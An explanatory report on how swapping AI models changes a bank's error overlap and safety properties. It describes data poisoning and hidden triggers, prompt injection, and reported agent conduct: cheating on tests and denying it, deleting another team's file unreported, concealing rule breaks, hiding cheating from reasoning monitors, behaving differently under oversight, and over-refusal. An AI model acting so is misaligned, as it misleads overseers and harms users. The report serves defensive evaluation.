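| Awkward | 1,800 | 15% | 270 | 40 |
| Very hard | 200 | 75% | 150 | 113 |
| All | 10,000 | 5% on average | 500 | 154 |

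If the models erred independently, we would expect 25 joint errors. The variance of θ adds another 129, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.27 in the joint-failure formula. The very hard clauses are only 2% of the total but account for nearly three quarters of the joint errors. Voting raises the error rate on these clauses because most models get them wrong. A majority of five models would misread a very hard clause 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one model.

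Even programs that rarely fail can fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the average program fails only twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five programs voting would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but achieving that rate in the example takes 17 programs. These failure probabilities are illustrative, because Eckhardt and Lee had little data on real ones.

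The formula applies whatever the reason an input is hard. A clause could have a high θ because it is ambiguous, or because all the builders learned from the same misleading textbook. In the second case, different methods should help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to builders who deliberately use different methods, and shows that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. The chance of a shared failure then depends on the covariance between the two groups' difficulties, which measures how far they find the same inputs hard. If the bank's second model came from builders who found a different 200 clauses very hard and the first 200 routine, the two models would share about 44 errors instead of 154.

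### The same text, gaps and planted documents

Foundation models learn mostly from text on the public web. Two vendors that collect it separately will probably end up with the same encyclopedias, statutes and manuals. If many websites copy a guide that misstates when a guarantee expires, models from several vendors could learn the same mistake. Leading vendors generally keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot measure how much of it overlaps.

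Models can also share a gap in their data. Cohen and colleagues analyse a rare group that makes up a share p of the population. A random sample of n cases misses this group entirely with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Suppose one clause in 10,000 uses an unusual form of guarantee, and a training set is a random sample of 10,000 clauses. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no example of the guarantee. If it contains none, no model trained on it has any evidence about such guarantees, however many models there are. With 30,000 clauses the chance falls to 5%, and every additional 23,000 or so clauses divides it by ten again. Foundation models are trained on vastly more text than this, so their shared gaps are likely to involve things that rarely appear in public, such as the wording of private contracts.

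Attackers could also plant text on the web for models to learn from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden behaviour. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The hidden behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a certain phrase, was harmless.

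At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work assumed an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for those models would mean about 600 times as much planted text. The larger models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

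This suggests that an attacker might not need to target each vendor separately. One set of documents on the public web could enter several vendors' training data and be enough to plant a behaviour in each vendor's model, even if the vendors train on very different amounts of text. But Souly and colleagues did not test this. Vendors filter their data differently, and their leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

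The risk that one planted behaviour affects several vendors' models also depends on how similar the vendors' defences are. Suppose the behaviour has a 10% chance of surviving one vendor's filters and later training. It would survive at all three of three vendors 0.1% of the time if their defences worked independently, but 10% of the time if they all failed on the same documents. A bank that tested a new model before switching to it would probably miss the behaviour, because the poisoned models in the study acted normally without the trigger phrase.

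### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This passes on skills cheaply, but the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misreads guarantees in thousands of worked answers, a student trained on them will probably misread guarantees too. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A firm that switched between those versions would change model families but still use a model trained on R1's outputs.

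*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared teacher leaves models open to the same attacks. In the language-model tests, an attack was a request altered to get a harmful answer that the model should refuse to give. Security tests usually report how often attacks succeed against one model, but this study estimated how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For ten models, that number would be ten if each had a separate weakness and one if they all had the same weakness.

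The researchers compared groups of open models before and after training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and again after training on reasoning attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. (The paper gives the Opus version as both 4.5 and 4.6.) They used 100 types of harmful request. The average number of attacks needed to break the whole group was:

| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
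|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The number fell each time, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-R1 had little effect on the six similar models and a large effect on the more varied group, while the reverse was true of Claude Opus.

A third group, of ten small models, shows why tests of one model at a time can miss the change. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the group's resistance to shared attacks fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. Group resistance was measured by the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the models. In a simpler experiment, 20 image classifiers learned from one teacher model to read handwritten digits. Afterward, breaking most of them took far fewer attacks, although each was about as hard to break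 as before.

The shared teacher may not explain the whole drop. The study compares each group before and after fine-tuning, not with a similar group whose members had different teachers. Many kinds of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and a model that gives a harmful answer to the unaltered request counts as broken without any attack. Weaker safety training could therefore account for part of the drop. The digit experiment is better evidence for a shared weakness because the resistance of individual classifiers hardly changed, but digit classifiers are very different from foundation models.

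Products from different companies can also start from the same open base model. Cohen and colleagues show that this makes the products more likely to fail together whenever some base models handle a given case worse than others. Suppose products built on one in ten base models misread a certain type of clause 90% of the time, while products built on the rest misread it 1% of the time. Two products with separately chosen base models would both misread such a clause about 1% of the time, but two products with the same base model would do so about 8% of the time.

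### Traits that mostly stay within one model family

Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that some inherited traits rarely pass between unrelated models. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, found that it largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

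Later work supports this but finds exceptions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

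Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small models to find out what a teacher and student must have in common for transfer to occur. They counted a transfer when a student favoured the target animal more than every student in a control group did. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 14% when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model. In these successful runs, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 2.5 across the two families. Transfer can occur without a common base, but the effect is much weaker.

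*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in one main direction. The shift makes the model mention cats and also happens to change which numbers it tends to produce. A copy of the model learns to produce those numbers by acquiring the same shift, so it also acquires the preference for cats. Another model represents concepts differently, so the numbers do not lead it to the same preference. To test this, Blank and colleagues shifted a Qwen model and an OLMo model towards various traits and checked how well each then predicted text from a model with the same trait. The shifts helped most reliably with text from the same model, and OLMo's shifts made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

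When the training data have meaning, however, preferences can pass between model families. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, this happened through ordinary written answers, even after filters had removed references to the target of the preference. Feng and colleagues examined one of these datasets, from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they remade the data with a different AI model as the filter, student models named Catholicism about half as often. So faults that show up in the content of a teacher's answers can probably spread to any student. This would explain how DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could affect models from several developers.

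Subliminal learning still matters to firms that swap between products built on the same base model, because it can pass on more than a favourite animal. Feng and colleagues also transferred a hidden trigger between copies of one model, using only the teacher's predictions on number sequences. Animal preferences transferred much more strongly with a common low-cost method of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. With the smallest add-on, 87% of a student's answers named cats, compared with 3% when the researchers retrained the whole model on the same data.

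### Preference training and common benchmarks

Most vendors finish a model with preference training, which teaches it to favour the kinds of answers that human or AI raters prefer. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that this training makes models' errors more alike. In their main experiment, ten copies of a Llama model traded on which of two answers to a question was correct. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% one copy managed alone.

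They also measured how closely errors matched among four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At these correlations, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which probably raised both correlations.

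To isolate the effect of preference training, Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 from just before and just after it. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%.

These before-and-after tests compare a model only with copies of itself, so they show that preference training makes one model's answers more consistent, but not that it makes two vendors' models more alike. It could make them more alike if the vendors hired the same raters or used the same AI model as a judge, but the study did not test this. Begin and colleagues suggest that the correlation of 0.40 between different models reflects shared knowledge. Some of the correlation could also come from hard questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

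Common benchmarks could have a similar effect, although Begin and colleagues did not test this either. Vendors compete on the same public tests, so they have more reason to fix the faults those tests reveal than to look for others. Suppose the public tests contain only routine loan clauses, and every vendor improves its model until it makes no mistakes on them. In the example with 10,000 clauses, each model's errors would fall from 500 to 420, but the errors common to both would only fall from 154 to 153. A bank using the second model to check the first would then catch 64% of the first one's errors, down from 69%, even though both models had improved.

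### What a change of vendor removes

How much a change of vendor helps depends on where the fault came from:

| Cause of the fault | Does a change of vendor remove it? |
|---|---|
| Chance events in one model's training | Usually |
| Hidden traits tied to one base model | Mostly, if the new model has a different base |
| Mistakes learned from a teacher model | Only if the new model did not learn from the same teacher |
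| Similar preference training | Partly, depending on how far the raters and judges overlap |
| Errors, gaps or planted text in public data | Often not |
| Cases that are hard for any model | No |

In Kim and colleagues' HELM results, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers barely more often than models from different companies, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from causes near the bottom of the table. Begin and colleagues found a bigger benefit from using different models, but they compared them with identical copies, which share every fault.

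Customers often cannot tell whether two models share a base or teacher, as with the Google and Writer models that made almost identical mistakes on HELM. A bank can ask vendors which base model they started from and whether they trained on another model's outputs. The answers would help it rule out obviously related pairs, but two models with different bases and teachers could still share faults from public data.

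### Choosing a fallback by error overlap

A more direct approach is to measure how much the models' errors overlap and choose a second model whose errors differ from the main model's. Eckhardt and Lee's theory allows this, because their formula describes the average over randomly chosen pairs, and two particular programs can fail on entirely separate inputs. A customer who tests several candidates may therefore find a pair that does much better than average.

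The best choice depends on what the second model is for. Suppose a bank's main model misreads 25 of the 500 agreements in its test file, and the bank has two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements misread | 20 | 30 |
| Main model's 25 errors that it repeats | 15 | 5 |
| Main model's 25 errors that it would catch | 10 | 20 |
| Disagreements for a lawyer to read | 15 | 45 |

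If the bank wants a backup for outages, where overlap hardly matters, it should choose A, which makes fewer errors. If the bank wants to check the main model's answers, B catches twice as many errors, but a lawyer has to read three times as many agreements. (The last two rows assume yes-or-no answers, so that two wrong models always agree.)

A test file of this size gives only rough estimates. With 25 errors to compare, the true share of the main model's errors that a candidate repeats could be anywhere from 39% to 79% for A and from 7% to 41% for B. The bank would need about 200 of those errors to estimate the share to within seven percentage points. At an error rate of 5%, lawyers would have to check about 4,000 agreements to find that many.

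When the bank picks the best of many candidates, the test also tends to understate how many of the main model's errors that candidate repeats. Suppose ten candidates all truly repeat 40% of those errors. By luck, the best of them will typically repeat only about six of the 25 in the test file, or 24%. The bank should therefore test that candidate again on new agreements before relying on the result, and again whenever either vendor updates its model.

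Even a large test file can miss gaps that two models share. If an unusual form of guarantee has never appeared in the bank's own records, it will not be in the test file either, so the models could look very different and still have the same blind spot. Cohen and colleagues warn that when the data lack the relevant cases, running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

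One suggested partial remedy is to split the training data. A bank that fine-tunes its own models could train the main model on half of its past agreements and the second model on the other half. Each model would probably make more errors than one trained on everything. But a theoretical result for yes-or-no decisions shows that, in difficult cases, the two can fail together less often than a single model trained on all the data would fail. This result assumes that some rule available to the models fits the data perfectly. Without that assumption, the two models' errors might overlap almost completely. If both start from the same foundation model, they can also inherit its blind spots.

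## Safety properties lost when one model replaces another

Replacing a system's model changes which cases the system gets wrong, and it can also remove safety properties that the system's owner relies on. These are behaviours that prevent harm, such as staying within permitted actions or admitting that a task is unfinished. A new model can lack some of them even if it matches the old one on ordinary work.

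Evidence about these behaviours comes from tests of the whole system, so replacing the model invalidates only some of it. For example, if the loan-review software lets the model read borrowers' records but not change them, that limit holds whichever model the bank uses, because the software enforces it.

Suppose the old model included personal data in 10 of every 1,000 answers, and the bank's filter, which looks for account numbers written in digits, caught nine of them. If the new model includes personal data in just as many answers but often writes the account numbers out in words, the same filter might catch only four, letting six leaks through instead of one.

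The system may also include other AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

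Replacing one agent could therefore change how the others behave. Suppose ten agents share a record of their work, and each has a 1% chance of cheating without any example to follow. The chance that at least one cheats and sets an example for the others is about 10%. Replacing one agent with a model that cheats half the time raises that chance to 54%. Tests run on the other nine before the swap would then be poor evidence of how they behave after it.

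### Behaviours that may not carry over

Many systems rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, but models vary in how reliably they do so. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security startup launched on 1 December 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 13% of the time against Astra and 44% against Neon. A new model can also refuse too much. For example, it might treat the chemicals named in a pesticide manufacturer's loan agreement as a warning sign, even though the old model ignored them.

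The bank also needs the model to follow its instructions over any text in the documents it reads. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that places instructions in content an agent retrieves, such as a document or web page. The borrower's hidden line of white text is an example. Google's published results for Gemini 4 Argon include a Gray Swan prompt-injection test in which attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Argon and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese news article *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (凤凰网, 2026). At those rates, a bank that received 1,000 agreements containing such attacks would expect 7 to work on Argon and 85 after a swap to Astra.

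Restraint matters more once a model can use tools. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reports that a UK safety evaluation found agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of its 3,607 reports as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access. These reports are unverified and there is no count of successful tasks, so a firm can use them to see what can go wrong but not to choose a model.

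Honesty about unfinished work is easy to overlook because it matters only when something else has failed. The bank's old model might write "I could not open schedule 3" when a file was damaged, and the lawyers would learn to look for such notes. If the new model summarises the agreement as if it had read every schedule, the lawyers lose a warning they depended on. Asking the model directly may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

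A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a bank uses a model to read contract clauses and sends a clause to a lawyer whenever the model's confidence falls below 80%. The old model misread 500 of 10,000 clauses, but its confidence was below 80% on 400 of those, so only 100 errors escaped review. A new model that also misreads 500 would have the same accuracy, but if its confidence is below 80% on only 100 of them, 400 errors would escape review.

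When the bank changes vendors, it also loses any custom training, because that training altered the old model's parameters. If the bank kept its training examples, it can use them to train the new model, but the result may differ. The effect of the same data can depend heavily on the training method, as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

### Cheating rates before and after a swap

Gray Swan's tracker roughly measures one of these properties. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks that they can complete by cheating, and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

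Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Multiplying each rate by 1,000 gives the number of incidents a firm should expect in 1,000 tasks like those in the test:

| Old model | New model | Incidents before | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 628 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 41 |
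| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 41 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 141 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Neon | 628 | 80 |

Most real tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat than those in the test. If only one task in 20 resembled the test tasks, the first swap would raise the expected number of cheating incidents from 0.4 to about 31 per 1,000 tasks, still a nearly eightyfold increase. The firm's other defences would then have much more cheating to catch. If they catch 90% of cheating in the original 1,000 tasks, about one incident gets through with Astra and about 63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. To get back to the old level, the firm would have to catch almost 99.9%.

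These figures are less precise than they look because the test has only 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Running a scenario several times shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how the model would behave in other situations. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had an incident rate of 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is barely outside that range, so the tracker is weak evidence that swapping one for the other would matter. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

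Models that behave very differently can also have the same average score. A score of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a firm might see constant cheating or none, depending on whether its work resembles that one scenario. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger for a bank, because Gray Swan did not choose its scenarios at random from any bank's workload.

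A firm replacing a model also can't rely on a single safety ranking. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. A firm that switched from a Gemini 4 model to an OpenAI model to reduce cheating could make its document reader easier to hijack. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest.

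### The same model in two products

A firm can lose a safety property without changing the underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. If a firm moved from Fable to Mythos, the new system would probably be just as good at reading contracts, and perhaps just as prone to cheating, since misuse safeguards aren't designed to stop that. But the firm could no longer rely on test results showing that Fable blocks requests for help with a cyberattack.

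One product name can also cover two models. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, its safeguards redirected queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put this at under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. At a bank, redirection might be rare for contract reviewers but common for cybersecurity staff. The cybersecurity staff would need test results for both models, even though the bank had bought only one product.

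A safety test should therefore record the product, its version and its settings, as well as the name of the model.

### Instructions that work on one model and fail on another

Firms often try to restore lost behaviours by giving the new model the old written instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well one set of instructions works across models. It gave 22 frontier models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a short instruction to solve the task legitimately, and a longer one that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The study audited all 1,518 runs.

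Without an instruction not to cheat, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. The instructions reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but they increased cheating in four models, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

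The four reversals are weak evidence about any particular model. Each model had only 23 runs per condition, so one more run with cheating raises its rate by more than four percentage points. The broader result is more reliable, because the same wording eliminated cheating in many models but not in others. The study did not test instructions that a firm had refined on one model and then moved to another, as happens in a swap. Such instructions might lose even more of their effect, because staff wrote them to suit one model's behavior.

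Some apparent disobedience comes from unclear wording. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. The model's written reasoning identified both the applicable rule and a way to comply, but the model broke the rule and concealed this from the user. A reply to the paper argued that part of the prompt was ambiguous, since it told the model to use a tool "to generate Python code", which is not the same as running the code. On that reading, some of the supposed violations were correct behaviour. The concealment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, but ambiguous instructions are still a problem when one model replaces another. The two models can interpret the same instruction in opposite ways, and the operator may not notice the ambiguity until the new model behaves differently.

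### New versions, cheaper models and silent substitutes

Some swaps happen without any decision by the customer, because the vendor updates or retires a model. The new version can be worse in some respects even if the vendor was trying to improve it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A customer told only that the new version was trained on more attacks would reasonably expect it to be harder to hijack.

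A newer version can also cheat much less often, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5, by Gray Swan's figures. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored Google's Argon at 53 on its index of general ability, up from 30 for Google's previous model in that class, and attributed the gains partly to fewer hallucinations, or made-up facts. Even an improvement like this can upset a system. For example, a bank that had set its confidence threshold on the old model would need to check it again.

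Many firms also use a gateway that sends easy requests to a cheaper model. A cheaper model doesn't always behave worse. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs, barely more than Astra's 0.8%, and in Artificial Analysis' figures for earlier versions of the two, Sol cost less than a quarter as much per task. A firm that sends 70% of its tasks to Sol and the rest to Astra should expect about 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks of the kind Gray Swan uses. If it used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Sol, it should expect about 440. The firm's safety tests therefore need to cover every model the gateway can use, in roughly the proportions it uses them.

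Undisclosed substitution is harder to deal with because the customer's logs don't record it. A company that hosts models could save money by answering some requests with a smaller or compressed model under the original name, and the customer would have to detect the change from the answers. Suppose the bank tests the model each day on 100 questions drawn from a large file of marked agreements, and the real model gets 5% wrong while the substitute gets 15% wrong. An alarm that sounds at 11 or more errors would give a false warning on about 1% of days and catch a complete substitution on 90% of days.

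If the provider substitutes only one request in ten, the error rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the alarm sounds on about 4% of days. Adding up a month of results would work better, because the bank would see about 180 errors in 3,000 questions instead of 150, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. But the bank would then know only that something had changed, after running on an unapproved mixture of models for a month. This method also fails if the substitute is equally accurate and differs only in a safety property, such as how it responds to hidden instructions.

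### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and some firms use software to scan that text for signs of bad behaviour. Such a monitor works only if the reasoning mentions the behaviour. Whether it does depends on the model, so a monitor that works well on one model may fail on its replacement.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model's written reasoning justifies an answer that it reached in some other way. One sign is that a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rates were 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. These models are old, but a firm that switched from ChatGPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini to save money would have had about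 27 times as much post-hoc rationalisation by this measure.

Training can also teach a model to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental training run in which a penalty for cheating accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

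If there were 100 cases of cheating at the start, the 26% rise would bring the total to 126. Cases mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while unmentioned cases would rise from 11 to 46. Although cheating had increased, a monitor that caught every mention would show a small improvement, and one that only counted suspicious words would show a large one. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

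The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product, so it doesn't show that a model on sale has this fault. But a customer who swaps models usually can't tell how the new vendor trained its model's reasoning. Cheng adds that Google's models generally control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, and that nobody knew how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this at its release because the test did not exist yet. A clean-looking record is less reassuring when a model can control its reasoning text, though having that ability doesn't mean the model is hiding anything.

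Monitors that check an agent's actions, such as which files it opened or deleted, should keep working relatively well after a model swap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation group METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. An action monitor still needs some adjustment for a new model, because the model may reach the same forbidden result in an unfamiliar way.

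### When a swap makes a system safer

Any of these differences can favour the new model. On Gray Swan's figures, a firm that switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon could expect its model to cheat nearly 90% less, and a long approval process would delay that improvement. Often the owner has never tested the existing system for these properties, and so has little basis for assuming that a swap would reduce safety.

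Replacing one model with another is unlikely to eliminate cheating, however. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations, and only one of the 22 models in Kouremetis' study avoided it. Vendors seem to differ mainly in how often their models cheat and in which situations.

A second model is a better check on cheating if it tends to cheat in different situations from the first, as with ordinary mistakes. A bank therefore has conflicting goals, because it wants a replacement that behaves like the old model and a checker that behaves differently from it.

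The bank can partly resolve this by separating rules from judgement. It can require every model to keep client data inside the system and to ignore commands in borrowers' documents. Among the models that pass, it can then prefer a pair that rarely misread the same ambiguous clauses. This works less well for honesty or calibrated confidence, because pass-or-fail rules for them are harder to write.

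### Regression tests and what they miss

A regression test runs the same cases before and after a change to find anything that got worse. Before swapping models, the bank would list the behaviours it relies on and the failure rate it can accept for each. It would then run both models through the complete system, using copies of the real tools so that a deleted record does no harm. The cases should include ordinary agreements as well as damaged files, conflicting instructions, tempting shortcuts and hidden commands. Running each case several times helps because models do not always give the same answer.

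Staff should compare the results case by case, because the two models can have equal totals even when the new one fails in ways the bank's other defences have never had to handle. After the test, the new model can run alongside the old one for a while without acting, and then take over a small share of the work.

The number of test cases the bank needs depends on the failure rate it can accept. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the file of 500 agreements. Independent cases are hard to find, and Zorz warns that a large collection of prompt injections may be mostly one attack repeated. If 2,000 attacks are rewordings of 20 methods, the bank can conclude from a perfect score only that fewer than about 14% of such methods work, not that fewer than 0.15% do.

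Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal further differences. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks. A bank could likewise have people or software design attacks for the new model, because the attacks it has on file are mostly those that caused problems for the old model.

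Some models also behave differently when they expect a check. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A model might therefore pass an obvious test but cheat in live work that looks unsupervised. Making test cases resemble real work reduces this problem, but the bank also has to keep checking samples of live work after the swap.

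Reviewers may not notice when a model cheats during a test. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool and human reviewers to look for cheating in past benchmark records. It warned that the process could miss cases and that its figures are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". If a review tool catches 90% of the old model's cheating but only 50% of the new one's, the new model will appear safer even if it cheats in 4% of cases and the old one in 3%.

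The old model may also be withdrawn before anyone can make the comparison. Google had already withdrawn Gemini 3 when someone tried to reproduce the Gemini 3 incident, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. A bank can protect itself by saving the old model's answers and actions on every test case while it still has access, but it can't run new cases after the model is withdrawn. It also needs to test likely replacements in advance, because an outage would leave no time to do so.

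## Outages, gateways and many users switching at once

A second vendor is most clearly useful in an outage, as long as the bank can reach it and it has enough capacity for the extra work.

### How failover works

Suppose the bank sends every request through a gateway. The gateway tries the main vendor first, and tries again if it gets an error or no reply within ten seconds. After five failures in a row, it sends all new requests to the backup, because otherwise every agreement would wait ten seconds or more for a vendor that isn't responding. It still sends the main vendor an occasional trial request, and switches back once several succeed.

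Many outages are partial, and a gateway may handle those by retrying requests without switching models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 June 2026 in which error rates on all Sonnet and Opus models reached about 10% for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 stayed at that level for another 80 minutes. If the errors were independent, two retries would have cut the failure rate from 10% to 0.1%.

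The gateway should count errors itself instead of waiting for the vendor to announce a problem. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a ChatGPT outage from April 2024. Users' complaints began to climb at about 17:30, and OpenAI's staff started investigating at 17:56. They took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, then ten minutes to fix it. A customer with working failover can avoid nearly all of that wait.

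### How often vendors are down

Chu and colleagues collected the outage records that vendors had published up to August 2024. Like OpenAI, they count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute of full outage:

availability = 1 − (full outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) / total minutes

Applied to their totals for each service, the formula gives these averages. (An API is the connection that a customer's own software uses.)

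| Service | Records begin | Availability | Equivalent hours down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | February 2021 | 99.82% | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 99.66% | 29.5 |
| Anthropic API | July 2023 | 99.92% | 7.3 |
| Claude app | July 2023 | 99.84% | 14.3 |

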